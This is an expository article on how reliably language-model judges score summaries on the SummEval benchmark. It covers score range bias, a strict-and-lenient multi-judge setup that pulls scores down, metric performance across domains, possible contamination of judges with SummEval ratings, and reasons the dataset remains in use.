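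The numbers used on a five-point scale can affect a judge's ratings. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a bias that appears when judges rate SummEval summaries on scales running from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7.

### Scores that are too low

Correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If people give three summaries 4, 4.5 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although the judge's scores are two to three points lower. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) also notes that correlation measures association, not agreement. The difference in level doesn't matter for ranking summaries, but it does if a system rejects every summary that scores below 4.

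*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift when several judges discussed a summary. The study used six models and 700 SummEval summaries, written by seven systems from 100 articles. In the main method, one copy of a model was told to be strict and another to be lenient. Both rated the summary, saw each other's scores and reasons, and could revise their ratings over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two ratings.

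The table compares this arrangement with others, with results averaged over the six models. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.447 |
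| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with discussion | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient judges, reasons shared but not scores | 3.67 | 0.99 | 0.368 |

The strict judge ranked the summaries almost as well as the single judge, but its scores were much further from the human scores. Reporting only correlations would have hidden most of this difference.

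Discussion between neutral judges did little harm, so the strict and lenient roles caused most of the damage. The final scores were well below the midpoint between what the strict and lenient judges gave when working alone, so the two roles did not cancel out. Hiding the scores made the results worse, which is evidence that the judges were not simply copying each other's numbers.

Two features of the SummEval test complicate the result. The single judge's prompt also described it as strict, so a neutral prompt might have given an even better baseline. So many human scores are 5, the maximum, that most disagreements with them can only be downward. But the downward shift also appeared on 600 Korean essays, where the human average was 3.49 and the judges had plenty of room to score higher. The single judge averaged 3.35 on these essays, and the strict and lenient pair averaged 2.90.

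### From older systems to current summaries

Some of SummEval's older systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating words, and much of a judge's correlation with human ratings can come from recognising those mistakes. Only two of the 17 systems averaged below 4 for consistency, but at least one of them appears in 31 of the 136 pairs of systems.

A metric that agrees with human ratings on one kind of document may not agree with them on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 metrics on seven datasets of news, scientific papers, government reports, social media posts and patents. SummaC's tau for factual accuracy was 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on scientific papers, but close to zero on patents. BERTScore's was 0.53 on SummEval and 0.52 on scientific papers, but −0.46 on government reports, where it tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people considered less accurate.

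Language-model judges did better on linguistic quality. One reached 0.76 for fluency on SummEval, and one reached a perfect 1.0 for coverage on patents. The patent score is uncertain because that dataset has only six systems. The judges' results on long documents were inconsistent.

Many of the summaries in these datasets also come from older models, so the datasets mostly test whether a metric works on another subject or a longer text. On summaries by newer models such as GPT-4 Turbo, the consistency checkers that Zhong and Litman tested barely correlated with human ratings, though this may be partly because the summaries varied little in quality.

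The most recent comparison, a 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, is more encouraging. Crowd workers ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Language-model judges, which could not rate their own summaries, did so in 70% to 95% of cases. Both groups also preferred the human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness.

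This shows that judges can recognise a large difference between human writers and current models. It is weaker evidence that they can choose between two summaries by current models, which is what most users need. The models' ranking also changed between datasets, so a judge that ranks them correctly on news may not do so on legal texts. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues note that the remaining factual errors are often subtle, such as a changed quantity or a reversed cause. SummEval has too few errors of any kind to show how well a judge detects subtle ones.

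### Whether judges have seen the answers

SummEval has been public since 2020, so models now tested on it may have been trained on its contents. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues think it likely that many models were trained on CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles. A judge trained on the articles might check their summaries slightly better, but training on the experts' scores would be a much bigger problem, because the judge could then reproduce those scores without evaluating the summaries.

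The training data of judge models almost certainly includes a few of the human ratings. Fabbri and colleagues' paper prints the experts' scores for several example summaries and the average scores of all 17 systems, so any model trained on the paper was trained on those scores. Whether models have memorised the full set of ratings is unknown, as none of the studies discussed here tested it directly. The modest correlations of recent judges suggest that they haven't, since GPT-5.4's tau of 0.33 with the ratings of individual summaries would be surprisingly low for a model that had memorised the ratings. Partial memorisation could still raise a judge's correlation by a few hundredths, as much as many of the reported differences between methods.

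Repeated use of a benchmark can have a similar effect. Researchers who try several prompts on SummEval and publish the best one have fitted their method to its human ratings, even if the model was never trained on them.

The best remedy for contamination is to test on new material. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned or wrote new human summaries that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, then repeated their comparison. The human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, so contamination had probably made the models look better than they were. This experiment tested models as writers, and a similar test of models as judges would need new articles, summaries and ratings. If a judge's correlation with human ratings was much lower on this new material than on SummEval, it might have learned the SummEval ratings.

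### Reasons to keep using SummEval

Despite these problems, few datasets can replace SummEval. Cong and colleagues chose it because it has several ratings of each summary on each dimension and records which rater gave each score. They know of no public summarisation dataset better suited to their kind of analysis. Without separate ratings, nobody could have estimated how well a fourth expert would do or discovered how little the crowd workers agreed with the experts.

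SummEval's articles are a random sample. REALSumm instead uses examples selected to cover a wide range of metric scores, which makes good and bad summaries easier to tell apart. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* found higher and more certain correlations on REALSumm, but considers SummEval closer to the real distribution of summaries.

One advantage of the old systems in SummEval is that they made many kinds of mistake. A judge that can't detect a repeated phrase or a misleading pronoun is unlikely to detect a subtler fault, so SummEval is useful for ruling out poor judges. It is also useful for comparing a new method with six years of earlier ones. To choose between good judges, researchers need ratings of current summaries. Deutsch and colleagues recommend having people directly compare the outputs of similar systems, because metrics are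 least reliable there.
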